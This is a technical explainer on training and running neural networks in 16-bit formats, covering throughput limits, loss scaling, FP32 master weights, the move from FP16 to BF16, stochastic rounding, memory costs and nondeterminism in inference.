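Each conversation has its own cache, so one read from memory can't serve several users. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that, on several models, the arithmetic intensity of the attention step stayed nearly constant as the number of simultaneous replies grew. Eventually, reading the caches used all the memory bandwidth, and total throughput stopped rising.

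The caches also have to fit in memory. An H100 has 80 GB, so next to 16 GB of weights it has room for the caches of 61 conversations of 8,000 tokens, far fewer than the 300 needed to make arithmetic the limit. Producing one token for each conversation means reading nearly 80 GB, which takes 24 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes little more than 1 millisecond. The total is about 2,500 tokens per second. In FP32, only 22 conversations would fit, and the total would be about 930 tokens per second. Using 16 bits therefore makes generation about 2.7 times as fast, more than the doubling expected from halving the bytes, because smaller weights also leave more room for caches. Larger models leave even less room. *FlashAccel* (2026) calculates that an H100 running Qwen3-32B, whose weights take up 64 GB, can hold at most eight requests of 8,000 tokens.

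### Why a whole training step gains less

Training handles thousands of tokens at once, so its large matrix multiplications are usually above the ridge point. The rest of the training step falls below it, because rescaling the numbers between layers, turning scores into probabilities and updating the weights all take little arithmetic per byte. Matrix units don't speed up these operations.

If matrix multiplication takes a share p of the time and becomes k times as fast, the whole step becomes

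1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. With 80% of the time in matrix multiplication and an 8-fold speedup, the new step takes 0.2 + 0.8/8 = 0.3 of the old time, so it is 3.3 times as fast. A 15-fold speedup would give 3.9, and infinitely fast matrix units would give 5. Storing the other numbers in 16 bits as well can help more than faster matrix units do. If memory limits the remaining 20% and its traffic halves, the step takes 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 of the old time and is 5 times as fast.

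Lowering precision again, to FP8, brings a smaller gain. In the 3.3-fold case, matrix multiplication takes up only a third of the new step, so doubling its speed again would make the whole step just 1.2 times as fast. The gain is smaller still if only part of the arithmetic changes. *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future* (2026) moved attention from BF16 to an 8-bit format on Nvidia B200s, left everything else in BF16, and raised training throughput by 4.9%.

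Large runs also spend time sending numbers between chips. *ZipCCL* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of this traffic is in BF16, which already takes half the volume of FP32, and compresses it further without losing information. In normally distributed data, seven of BF16's 256 exponent values cover about 97% of the numbers, so a 3-bit code can replace the 8-bit exponent for nearly all of them. On 64 GPUs, this made training 1.16 to 1.18 times as fast without changing the arithmetic, so traffic between chips had been taking up a significant share of the training time.

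### Measured speedups

The V100, released in 2017, had a peak FP16 throughput 8 times its peak FP32 throughput. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021), which used the V100's FP32 throughput as its baseline, gives the usual speedup from mixed-precision training as 2 times for image models and up to 4 times for language models. If only matrix multiplication ran faster, and by a factor of 8, Amdahl's law implies that it took 57% of the FP32 step time for a speedup of 2 and 86% for a speedup of 4. The true shares were probably a little lower, since moving fewer bytes also speeds up the rest of the step.

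Most recent measurements also show a speedup of around 2. Kang, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Training Time Prediction for Mixed Precision-based Distributed Training*, timed training steps of Llama 3.1-8B on eight H100s in FP32, FP16 and mixed precision, and found that the time varied by a factor of about 2.4. *GPU-Accelerated Optimization of Transformer-Based Neural Networks for Real-Time Inference* (2026) found that inference with the older language models BERT and GPT-2 was 1.9 to 2.0 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, on both an A100 and an RTX 3090 gaming card.

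Part of the reason is that "FP32" in such comparisons often means TF32. PyTorch, the most widely used software for neural networks, has a setting that sends FP32 matrix multiplications through the TF32 matrix units. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) uses this setting, so it lists the A100's "FP32" peak as 156 trillion FLOP/s, half its BF16 peak. The ordinary cores reach only 20 trillion. If a benchmark doesn't give the setting, its baseline could be nearly eight times faster than a reader assumes.

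Sartor and Mentasti (2026) report a much larger gain in *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries*. They trained networks to identify pairs of stars in simulated data from LISA, a planned gravitational-wave detector in space. On an A100, training steps ran 10 to 43 times as fast in BF16 as in FP32, and the largest networks sped up the most.

Their FP32 baseline was unusually slow. They did not allow TF32, so the FP32 multiplications ran on the ordinary cores, where the A100's peak is a sixteenth of its BF16 peak. They had also switched off autotuning, in which the software tries several ways of doing a multiplication and keeps the fastest, because it had produced wrong FP32 results without warning on an earlier version of the network. The lack of autotuning probably explains most of the gain beyond a factor of 16. BF16 also allowed a faster program for part of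 the attention step, but changing only attention to BF16 gained at most 8%. The result fairly measures what BF16 saved for a project that would otherwise have needed strict FP32. For someone already using TF32, the faster arithmetic would give at most a factor of 2.

Some networks gain little or no speed from 16-bit arithmetic. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) reports training the weather model Pangu-Weather on eight B200s at 5.9 samples per second in BF16, 5.5 in FP16 and 3.9 in TF32, so BF16 was 1.5 times as fast as TF32. On eight B300s, a newer version of the chip, training ran at only 0.7 to 0.9 samples per second in every format. Four B300s were faster than eight, so arithmetic was not the bottleneck on the eight B300s. In *AutoBCI* (2026), a study of three small networks that classify brain signals, BF16 reduced memory use, but all three trained fastest in FP32. Networks that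 small leave most of a GPU idle in any format, and converting between formats adds work.

### Utilisation in large runs

Even a program that only multiplies large matrices falls short of the peak speed on the data sheet. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) ran a long BF16 multiplication on an H100 and recorded the chip's clock speed. The peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s is calculated at 1,830 MHz, but power and temperature limits kept the average at 1,352 MHz. At that clock speed, the chip can reach at most 74% of its peak.

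Training runs well below the hardware's peak speed. The usual measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which counts the operations the model requires, roughly 6 per weight for each token, and divides them by the number the hardware could perform at peak speed in the same time. It excludes repeated work, such as recomputing results discarded to save memory. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, describe 35–50% as healthy, but a group of Nvidia's own clusters averaged about 20%. Another set of 608 training jobs on H100s, using 8 to 5,888 GPUs each, averaged 25%.

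Other recent figures for BF16 training cover a wide range:

| Run | Chip | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, tuned benchmark | GB200 | 44% |
| Beam language model, steady operation | B300 | 21% |
| Beam, including slow periods after restarts | B300 | 18% |
| RankMixer, a recommendation model | A800 | 1.4% |

The first row comes from Hu's *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), the next two from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and the last from *EvoSkillRec* (2026). Most of the work in a recommendation model is looking up entries in huge tables, which takes almost no arithmetic, so faster matrix units barely speed it up.

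MFU figures can also be wrong, because they depend on a correct count of the model's operations. One of Nvidia's jobs reported 54% and appeared to be among the best in the fleet, but counters on the chips showed about 26%. The software had assumed that parts of the model were wider than they were. With the correct count, the job's MFU was 18%.

For runs in FP8, utilisation depends on which peak is used. A run that does 400 trillion FLOP/s on an H100 is at 40% of the BF16 peak but 20% of the FP8 peak. Most such runs mix formats, so Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak, which is the total number of operations divided by the time they would take if each ran at the peak for its format. A GB200 has a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 5,000 trillion in FP8, so a run that does half its operations in each format has an effective peak of 3,333 trillion.

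They applied this to a run on 6,144 GB200s that mixed BF16, FP8 and NVFP4. The engineers switched the whole run to BF16 several times while looking for faults, and the throughput per GPU stayed roughly the same. The shorter formats therefore made the run little or no faster, and utilisation was higher in BF16 only because its peak throughput is lower. In separate tests with large matrices on a GB200, however, FP8 multiplications ran 1.8 times as fast as BF16 ones, and NVFP4 multiplications 3.4 times as fast.

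Hu's benchmark gives one explanation for such losses. With Nvidia's standard software, training Llama-3 8B in NVFP4 was 1.5 times as fast as in BF16, although NVFP4's peak speed is 4 times as high. Before each multiplication, the software has to find the scale factors, convert the numbers and arrange them in the order the matrix units need. When separate programs do these steps, each writes its results to memory for the next to read, and this traffic takes up much of the time that 4-bit arithmetic saves. Hu combined the steps so that the numbers stay on the chip, and reached twice the BF16 speed with a related 4-bit format. Some of that difference arose because the BF16 version recomputed more of its intermediate results. The fastest version did about 2,200 trillion useful FLOP/s, which is 88% of the GB200's BF16 peak but 22% of its 4-bit peak.

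## How networks are trained in 16 bits without losing accuracy

Rounding every number to 16 bits often makes a network learn worse or not at all. The standard remedy is mixed-precision training, which Narang and colleagues at Baidu and Nvidia published in 2017. They did nearly all multiplication in FP16 and added three safeguards: an FP32 master copy of the weights, a scaled loss, and sums in FP32. Large training runs still follow this outline, although most now use BF16 without loss scaling.

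### One training step

In the pseudocode below, `master` holds the FP32 weights, `scale` is a constant such as 1,024, and `rate` is the learning rate.

```
weights = to_fp16(master)              # 1. round a copy of the weights
loss    = forward(weights, batch)      # 2. multiply in FP16, add in FP32
loss    = loss × scale                 # 3. scale the loss
grads   = backward(weights, loss)      # 4. multiply in FP16, add in FP32
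grads   = to_fp32(grads) ÷ scale       # 5. undo the scaling
if all grads are finite:               # 6. check for overflow
    master = master − rate × grads     # 7. update the FP32 weights
```

Lines 2 and 4 contain nearly all the arithmetic. They take about 6 FLOP per weight per token, and a batch for a large language model can hold millions of tokens. The other lines take only a few operations per weight per batch. Line 5 comes directly after the backward pass so that later steps that use the gradients, such as capping their overall size, work with the same settings as in FP32. If line 6 finds an infinity or a NaN, the program skips the weight update and moves on to the next batch.

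### Master weights

Training changes a weight through many small updates, and rounding can erase all of them. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives 1.000977 in FP16 but leaves the weight at 1 in BF16.

FP16 fails too when the update is smaller. Half of its step above 1 is 1/2,048, and anything less than that vanishes. Narang and colleagues therefore warn about updates more than 2,048 times smaller than the weight. (The exact limit is between 2,048 and 4,096, depending on where the weight lies between two powers of two. In BF16 it is between 256 and 512, and in FP32 it is above 16 million.)

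Ordinary training runs produce updates this small. Most large language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into updates) that keeps two running averages for every weight. Leaving out some small corrections, it works like this:

momentum = β₁ × momentum + (1 − β₁) × gradient

variance = β₂ × variance + (1 − β₂) × gradient²

weight = weight − rate × momentum ÷ √variance

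The constants β₁ and β₂ are slightly below 1, often 0.9 and 0.95. Dividing by √variance cancels out the size of the gradient, so an update is usually about as large as the learning rate or smaller.

*Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues, 2026) reports a median weight of 0.025 in a language model with 1.5 billion weights. An update to a weight of that size is rounded away if it is smaller than half a step, which is 0.00006 in BF16 and 0.000008 in FP16. Learning rates for large language models often peak near 0.0001 and later fall to a tenth of that. The early updates would change such a weight in either format, but the late ones, at 0.00001, would change it only in FP16.

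With an FP32 master copy, the late updates add up. After seven updates in the same direction, the master weight has moved by 0.00007, more than half a BF16 step, so the 16-bit copy changes too.

Narang and colleagues tested this on a network that transcribes Mandarin speech. With FP32 master weights, it matched the accuracy of ordinary FP32 training. When they applied the updates directly to FP16 weights, it lost 80% of its accuracy in relative terms. Some of this loss may have come from underflow in the updates. About 5% of the weight gradients were already below 2⁻²⁴, the smallest positive number FP16 can hold, and multiplying by the learning rate makes them smaller still. Narang and colleagues also note that some networks train well without master weights.

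Even with master weights, the forward pass uses only the rounded copy, which can stay the same when updates to the master weights are small. Nazemi and colleagues saw this in reinforcement learning, where learning rates are often a hundred times lower. After four updates, only 1.2% of the BF16 weights had changed, compared with 9.2% of the FP16 weights. When they rounded the copy stochastically (up or down at random, so that it is correct on average), BF16 training reached the same results as FP16 training in no more steps.

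### Loss scaling

Gradients are often too small for FP16 to represent. By the chain rule, multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies every gradient by the same constant, so one extra multiplication before the backward pass brings them into FP16's range. Dividing the gradients by the constant afterwards, in FP32, restores their original size. If the constant is a power of two, scaling changes only the exponents and adds no rounding error.

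Narang and colleagues recorded the gradients of Multibox SSD, a network that finds objects in photographs, while training it in FP32. Two thirds of the values were exactly zero. Many of the others were below FP16's minimum of 2⁻²⁴, while much of the upper part of FP16's range was unused. Training in FP16 without scaling diverged, meaning that the loss grew instead of shrinking. A scale factor of only 8 was enough to prevent this. Since 8 is 2³, it brought gradients between 2⁻²⁷ and 2⁻²⁴ into FP16's range, and training evidently did not depend on the smaller ones.

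Other networks need a larger factor. Without scaling, bigLSTM, a big language model of the time, trained normally for 300,000 steps and then fell behind its FP32 counterpart. A factor of 128 was enough for it to match FP32. In Birchfield's deliberately extreme 12-layer network, just raising the first layer's average gradient to FP16's smallest positive number would take a factor of about 22,500.

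The largest gradient times the factor must also stay below 65,504. Within that limit, a larger factor does no harm. In the 2017 experiments, the factors ranged from 8 to about 32,000, and many networks needed no scaling.

The largest gradient changes during training, so a fixed factor that works at the start may overflow later. Narang and colleagues left automatic adjustment to future work, and it has since become standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

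1. Start with a large factor, such as 2¹⁵ = 32,768.
2. If any gradient comes out as infinity or NaN, skip the update and lower the factor.
3. After a set number of steps in a row without overflow, raise the factor.

PyTorch's version of dynamic loss scaling is called GradScaler. The method keeps the scaling factor close to the largest value that doesn't make the gradients overflow, but it occasionally wastes a batch. It can't help when the gradients themselves keep growing. The program then skips one update after another while the factor falls towards zero.

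### Adding up in FP32

A layer that takes in 4,096 numbers adds up 4,096 products for each output. If every product is 0.5, the correct sum is 2,048, and an FP32 total reaches it exactly. A 16-bit total stops growing at 1,024 in FP16 and at 128 in BF16, because adding another 0.5 rounds back to the same number.

In real networks the products have mixed signs, so their sums stay smaller and the errors are less severe, but a 16-bit total still loses some low digits at almost every addition. Narang and colleagues found that some networks could not match FP32 accuracy unless the products were added in FP32. In *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020), Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues say that the wider accumulator needs little hardware compared with a 32-bit multiplier, and they expect it to remain standard.

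Other long sums stay in FP32, such as those that turn a language model's scores into probabilities or compute averages for normalisation. These steps read and write 16-bit numbers and use FP32 only for the arithmetic in between. Memory bandwidth limits their speed, so the wider arithmetic didn't slow training down.

The steps that need FP32 vary by model, and engineers still find new ones by trial and error. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a large mixture-of-experts model, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The router and the calculation that encodes each token's position in the text both run in FP32. The loss jumped noticeably more often early in training when position encoding ran in BF16.

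### The results from 2017

With these safeguards, Narang and colleagues matched FP32 on more than a dozen networks without changing any other training settings. A selection:

| Network | Measure | FP32 | Mixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (image classification) | Accuracy | 75.92% | 76.04% |
| Inception v3 (image classification) | Accuracy | 73.85% | 74.13% |
| Faster R-CNN (object detection) | Detection score | 69.1% | 69.7% |
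| Multibox SSD (object detection) | Detection score | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| DeepSpeech 2, English | Character errors | 2.20% | 1.99% |
| DeepSpeech 2, Mandarin | Character errors | 15.82% | 15.01% |

The mixed-precision results are slightly better in every row, but this is weak evidence of a real improvement because the paper doesn't show how much these scores vary between repeated runs. In its translation experiments, three FP32 runs with identical settings gave noticeably different results. The gain is largest for the speech models, where the paper suggests that rounding may act as a regulariser, a source of noise that keeps a network from memorising its training data. Those models ran on older chips that stored numbers in FP16 but had no tensor cores.

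None of the six image classifiers, including ResNet-50, needed loss scaling, but all of them used master weights. The two speech models had 115 million and 215 million weights. Within five years, companies were training language models hundreds of times as large, and FP16 became much harder to manage.

### Why large language models moved to BF16

Kalamkar and colleagues, from Intel and Facebook, published the first broad test of BF16 training in 2019. They had no BF16 hardware for it, so they rounded FP32 numbers to the nearest BF16 value before each operation and ran the operation in FP32. This method measures the effect on accuracy but not on speed.

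ResNet-50 reached the same accuracy in BF16 as in FP32. AlexNet, an older image classifier, scored 57.2% in BF16 and 57.4% in FP32. A German-to-English translation model scored 29.3 in both formats on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and a smaller Vietnamese-to-English model scored 18.3 in BF16 and 17.1 in FP32. All the BF16 runs used the same settings as the FP32 runs, without loss scaling.

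BF16 needs no loss scaling because it has the range of FP32. Kalamkar and colleagues point out that finding the right scale factor had been slow for some kinds of network, especially recurrent ones. They kept the other two safeguards, FP32 sums and FP32 master weights. BF16 needs master weights even more than FP16 does because it rounds more coarsely.

For large language models, overflow was the bigger problem with FP16. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes training a model with 175 billion weights at Meta, using FP16 weights and dynamic loss scaling on 992 A100s. The loss diverged repeatedly, and around the same time the scale factor fell towards zero and the numbers in the last layer grew sharply. The engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) where the factor was still at least 1, lowered the learning rate and resumed training. Resetting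 the factor alone fixed only some of the divergences, so FP16's narrow range may not have been the original cause. The numbers in the network were also growing for some other reason, and FP16 left little room for that growth.

*BLOOM* (2022) describes similar trouble in developing an open multilingual model with 176 billion weights. Test runs with 104 billion weights diverged beyond recovery in FP16 on V100s, which don't support BF16. The final run used BF16 on A100s, and the instability disappeared. The hardware and model size changed too, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. The final model also had an extra normalisation step after its first layer, according to *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022).

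Zeng and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu.AI, stayed with FP16 for their model of 130 billion weights. Their test runs had sudden jumps in the loss that became more frequent as training went on, and they spent months looking for the causes. The numbers in the deeper layers grew extremely large, which they fixed with a different normalisation method. The scores in the attention step also grew beyond FP16's range. They noticed too that collapses usually came after a spike in the gradients of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. Multiplying those gradients by 0.1 removed most of the jumps. The final run diverged only three times, and shrinking the same gradients further let it finish.

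They used FP16 despite this because BF16 took about 15% more memory in their tests, as their software accumulated its gradients in FP32, and because they wanted people with V100s to be able to run the model. Their success shows that FP16 can work at this size, but it took months of engineering to avoid a problem that BF16's range makes much less likely. In 2026, Nazemi and colleagues tried FP16 for reinforcement learning on a model with 397 billion weights and still saw frequent overflows, even with a scale factor of only 1,024.

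BF16 has costs of its own because of its coarse steps, and some reinforcement-learning work has gone back to FP16 for that reason.

### Where the memory goes

Mixed precision does not reduce the total memory a program uses to store data for each weight, although people often say it halves memory use. The table gives the bytes per weight when training with Adam, based on Zamirai and colleagues' list of which numbers have 16 bits and which have 32.

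| | FP32 | Mixed precision | Everything in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for the forward and backward passes | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| FP32 master weights | – | 4 | – |
| Gradients | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Adam's momentum | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Adam's variance | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 8 |

A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs 128 GB in both FP32 and mixed precision. Storing the weights and gradients in 16 bits saves 4 bytes per weight, but the FP32 master copy uses those 4 bytes. Some programs also keep the gradients in FP32, which raises the mixed-precision total to 18 bytes per weight if the 16-bit copy of the weights stays in memory.

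The saving comes from activations, the outputs of each layer, which the program has to keep until the backward pass uses them. They take 4 bytes each in FP32 and 2 in mixed precision. With N weights and A stored activations, the totals are

FP32: 16N + 4A bytes

mixed precision: 16N + 2A bytes

Mixed precision cuts memory by 48% if a run stores 100 activations per weight, by 36% if it stores 10, and by only 10% if it stores one. The number of activations grows with the batch size. Narang and colleagues reported that total memory roughly halved, which was possible because their networks were small compared with their batches. Large language models have many more weights, and their training programs often discard activations and recompute them later, so the fixed 16 bytes per weight take up a larger share of memory.

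*FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports peak memory use of 175 GiB when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B in mixed precision (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). At 16 bytes per weight, the weights, gradients and Adam's averages account for about 120 GiB of that. Most of the remaining 55 GiB was presumably activations, which would have taken twice the space in FP32.

Current software can reduce the fixed part of memory use. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper about Nvidia's library for large training runs, describes storing both of Adam's averages in BF16. This cuts the mixed-precision total from 16 bytes per parameter to 12 and leaves the FP32 master weights as the largest item.

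### Training without master weights

Keeping everything in 16 bits would halve the fixed memory to 8 bytes per weight. Zamirai and colleagues tried this in 2020 with BF16 and round-to-nearest. BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 7 percentage points lower than in FP32 on new examples and 16 points lower on its training data. Keeping only the weights in FP32 closed the gap. So rounding in the weight update caused the lower scores, while rounding in the forward and backward passes did little harm.

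They also proved, for a simplified kind of network, that round-to-nearest makes training stop at some distance from the best weights. Lowering the learning rate, which normally brings the weights closer to their best values, makes them stop further away, because smaller updates are rounded away sooner.

One remedy is stochastic rounding, which Gupta and colleagues had used for 16-bit fixed point. With it, BF16 training matched FP32 in five of the seven applications that Zamirai and colleagues tested. Kahan summation, an old technique from numerical computing, closed the remaining gaps. It stores whatever the last rounding removed from each weight in a second 16-bit number, then adds that number to the next update. If a BF16 weight starts at 1 and each update is 0.001, the weight stays at 1 for three updates while the second number grows to 0.003. The fourth update brings the total to 1.004,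 which rounds up to 1.0078, and the second number becomes −0.0038 because the weight has moved too far. The second number adds 2 bytes per weight, for a total of 10.

In *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training*, Ozkara, Yu and Park (2025) extended stochastic rounding to larger language models. They kept the weights, gradients and both of Adam's averages in BF16 and rounded only the weight update stochastically. The table gives the perplexity on new text, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

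| Weights in the model | BF16, round-to-nearest | Mixed precision | BF16, stochastic rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 16.38 | 14.45 | 14.07 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.81 | 10.48 | 10.46 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.64 | 10.11 | 10.05 |

The largest model also used 21% less memory and trained 1.54 times as fast as it did with PyTorch's automatic mixed precision. Most of that speedup comes from the fact that this baseline keeps the weights and many operations in FP32. Stochastic rounding was only 1.03 times as fast as a version that does almost everything in BF16 and keeps FP32 master weights, as in the pseudocode above, so its main benefit is saving memory.

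With this method, an update much smaller than a step moves the weight only rarely, so progress becomes erratic when the learning rate is low. Ozkara and colleagues got their best results with learning rates two to four times the usual ones. At those rates, mixed-precision training diverged for four of the five models. When several GPUs hold copies of the same weights, they must use the same random numbers, or the copies drift apart.

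The accuracy results are encouraging, but the runs were short. The model with 6.7 billion weights was trained on 20 billion tokens, or about 3 per weight, while a common rule of thumb for the best use of compute is about 20 tokens per weight. Vanishing updates do the most harm late in training, when the learning rate is low, so a longer run would be a harder test. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) gives some independent support, since it found that BF16 weights with stochastic rounding performed nearly as well as FP32 weights even with very small batches.

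Stochastic rounding also adds noise, and Wang and Mahoney (2026), in *Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, worked out how that noise affects a simplified linear network. They rounded the inputs to the forward and backward calculations separately and averaged the weights over the whole run to get the final model. Only rounding in the backward calculation changed how fast the error falls as compute grows. Their network keeps its weights exact, so the result applies more to 16-bit arithmetic in general than to master weights.

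Another approach keeps some of the extra precision but stores it more compactly. In mixed precision, the 16-bit copy repeats information already in the master weight. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues instead store the BF16 weight and an 8-bit correction. The exact weight must lie within half a step of the BF16 weight, or it would have rounded to a different number. The correction therefore needs no exponent, and its 8 bits only record the position within that interval. Together the two parts work like a 24-bit master weight.

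They also stored the gradients in BF16 and each of Adam's averages in 8 bits, which brought the total to 7 bytes per weight. Peak memory for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 175 to 113 GiB, and the update step took no longer. After fine-tuning, the model solved 75.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 75.1% for the ordinary method. A small GPT-2 model trained from scratch reached a loss of 3.265, compared with 3.263 for the ordinary method.

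*ECO* (Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues, January 2026) went further and removed the master weights from training with 8-bit weights, where rounding is much coarser. After each update, the method rounds each weight and adds the amount lost to rounding, suitably scaled, to Adam's momentum, which the program already stores. With β₁ at 0.9, the next update returns a tenth of the lost amount and later updates return the rest. The table shows the loss on new text for a model with 800 million weights, trained on 100 tokens per weight.

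| Weights | Rounding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 with FP32 master weights | nearest | 2.531 |
| FP8 with FP32 master weights | nearest | 2.534 |
| FP8 only | nearest | diverged |
| FP8 only | stochastic | 2.947 |
| FP8 only, with the error added to momentum | stochastic | 2.540 |

In 8 bits, stochastic rounding alone was clearly not enough, but adding the rounding error to momentum recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. This method cut the memory for master weights and Adam's averages from 12 bytes per weight to 9. The largest model trained from scratch with it had 2.1 billion weights, so its behaviour in the largest training runs is unknown.

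Some methods that drop FP32 master weights save no memory. *M+Adam* (2026) combines Adam's additive updates with multiplicative ones, so that small updates can still change BF16 master weights. This requires a third running average for each weight, so each weight and its averages take up 8 bytes, the same as an FP32 master weight with two BF16 averages.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises keeping FP32 master weights for long runs and low learning rates, and says that BF16 alone often works for short fine-tuning with a high learning rate. Nvidia's Megatron Core keeps FP32 master weights even when it does the matrix multiplications in 8 or 4 bits.

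## Accuracy and repeatability when a model runs in 16 bits

Running a trained model doesn't change its weights, so it avoids the vanishing updates that make 16-bit training difficult. Rounding could still affect the model's answers. Tests of language models show no clear loss of average accuracy in 16 bits, but individual answers often change from one run to the next.

### Average accuracy

Qi and colleagues ran a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, which writes out long working before it answers, in three formats. They took the questions from two American mathematics competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, and limited each answer to about 8,000 or 32,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 32 attempts at each question.

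| Test and token limit | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC, 8,000 | 50.38 | 50.60 | 51.54 |
| AMC, 32,000 | 62.35 | 63.10 | 62.42 |
| AIME, 8,000 | 22.60 | 20.10 | 22.30 |
| AIME, 32,000 | 29.90 | 30.94 | 28.44 |

No format is best throughout, and sampling noise is large enough to explain the differences. The program picked tokens at random, so a second run in the same format would also have given a different score. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each AIME score rests on 960 answers. With the longer limit, the model got 287 of them right in BF16, 297 in FP16 and 273 in FP32. If a share p of n independent answers is correct, the standard error of the score is

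√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.3 and n = 960, this is 1.5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two formats is 2.1 points. The true values of both are somewhat lower, because the model gets some questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The largest AIME gap is 2.5 points, little more than one standard error. Given these scores, BF16 is unlikely to lose more than 3 or 4 points on these questions, but a loss of 1 or 2 points could easily go undetected. The scores are also not evidence that FP16 is more accurate than FP32.

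Weather forecasting allows a more sensitive test, because forecast errors vary continuously while an answer is only right or wrong. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (Siegert, 2026) tested five AI weather models with 62 million to 1.26 billion weights, all originally released in FP32. Each model made 10-day forecasts from 52 starting dates in 2024, once in FP32 and once with its network in FP16. Siegert compared the forecasts with ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather. Both forecasts in a pair started from the same conditions, so the comparison could detect changes in error of well under 1%.

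The weather data had to stay in FP32, along with the steps that convert physical units to numbers around 1 and back. Sea-level pressure is about 100,000 pascals, above FP16's limit of 65,504. When Siegert converted everything in Aurora, the largest model, to FP16, it produced only infinities and NaNs from the first step. BF16 can hold the pressure, but near 290 kelvin the values it can represent are 2 kelvin apart. Rounding the temperatures to BF16 typically changed them by 0.57 kelvin, while the models' one-day forecasts were off by 0.7 to 1.0 kelvin. Rounding after the temperatures had been converted to numbers around 1 changed them by 0.03 kelvin.

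When the weather data stayed in FP32, running the network in FP16 changed the global forecast error by at most 1.4% for FourCastNet and about 0.5% for the other four models. Up to day 8, the loss of accuracy was equivalent to forecasting less than an hour further ahead. FourCastNet did worse in the tropics, where its error for the height of a mid-level pressure surface rose by up to 12%.

On a gaming card with 16 GB of memory, the forecasts ran 1.3 to 3.5 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32 and used 1.4 to 3.7 times less energy. Aurora had the largest speedup, partly because the model doesn't fit on the card in FP32, so the program had to load its weights piece by piece.

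BF16 was just as fast but less accurate for every model. Over the first five days it raised the errors for temperature and pressure by up to 3% for three of the models, by 5–25% for Aurora and by 8–66% for FourCastNet. Its wider range brought no benefit, since the largest number in any of the networks was 1,733. BF16's coarse steps can therefore make results meaningfully less accurate, at least for models that feed their numerical output back in as the next input. A language model feeds back a chosen token, which a small error usually doesn't change.

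By day 10, individual FP16 and FP32 weather forecasts differed from each other by 3–40% of the typical forecast error, although they were about equally accurate on average. Small differences grow in a chaotic system, and something similar happens when a language model writes a long answer.

### Why the order of addition matters

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so adding a positive number below 0.0039 to 1 gives 1. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 therefore gives 1, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives 1.0078.

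- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1.

In FP32, both orders give 1.0043. Order can still change other sums in FP32, but only slightly. For example, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 differ by about 0.000000015.

Matrix units usually add in FP32, but the program then rounds the finished sum to 16 bits. If two FP32 sums lie just on either side of the midpoint between two adjacent BF16 numbers, they round to different numbers, and a tiny difference becomes one of up to 0.8%. The next layer uses the rounded value as its input.

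The order of addition depends on the kernel, the program that runs one operation on a chip. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains how the order can change in matrix multiplication. Usually each of the chip's cores calculates its own block of results, adding up the whole sum for each one. A small batch has too few blocks to keep all the cores busy, so the software may switch to a kernel that splits each sum between several cores and combines their partial sums at the end. This is faster, but it groups the terms differently.

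A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can give slightly different numbers at different times. Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order to the unpredictable timing of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this for language models. It ran the same BF16 multiplication 1,000 times and got identical bits each time, and it says the forward pass normally has no step whose result depends on timing. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about the server software SGLang, also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of differing outputs.

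The number of chips also affects the result. When several GPUs share a layer, each can compute part of every sum, so four GPUs group the terms differently from two. GPU models also differ in the kernels they use and in how their matrix units round internally. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* compared seven matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100 with FP32 arithmetic, and none gave identical bits on all three.

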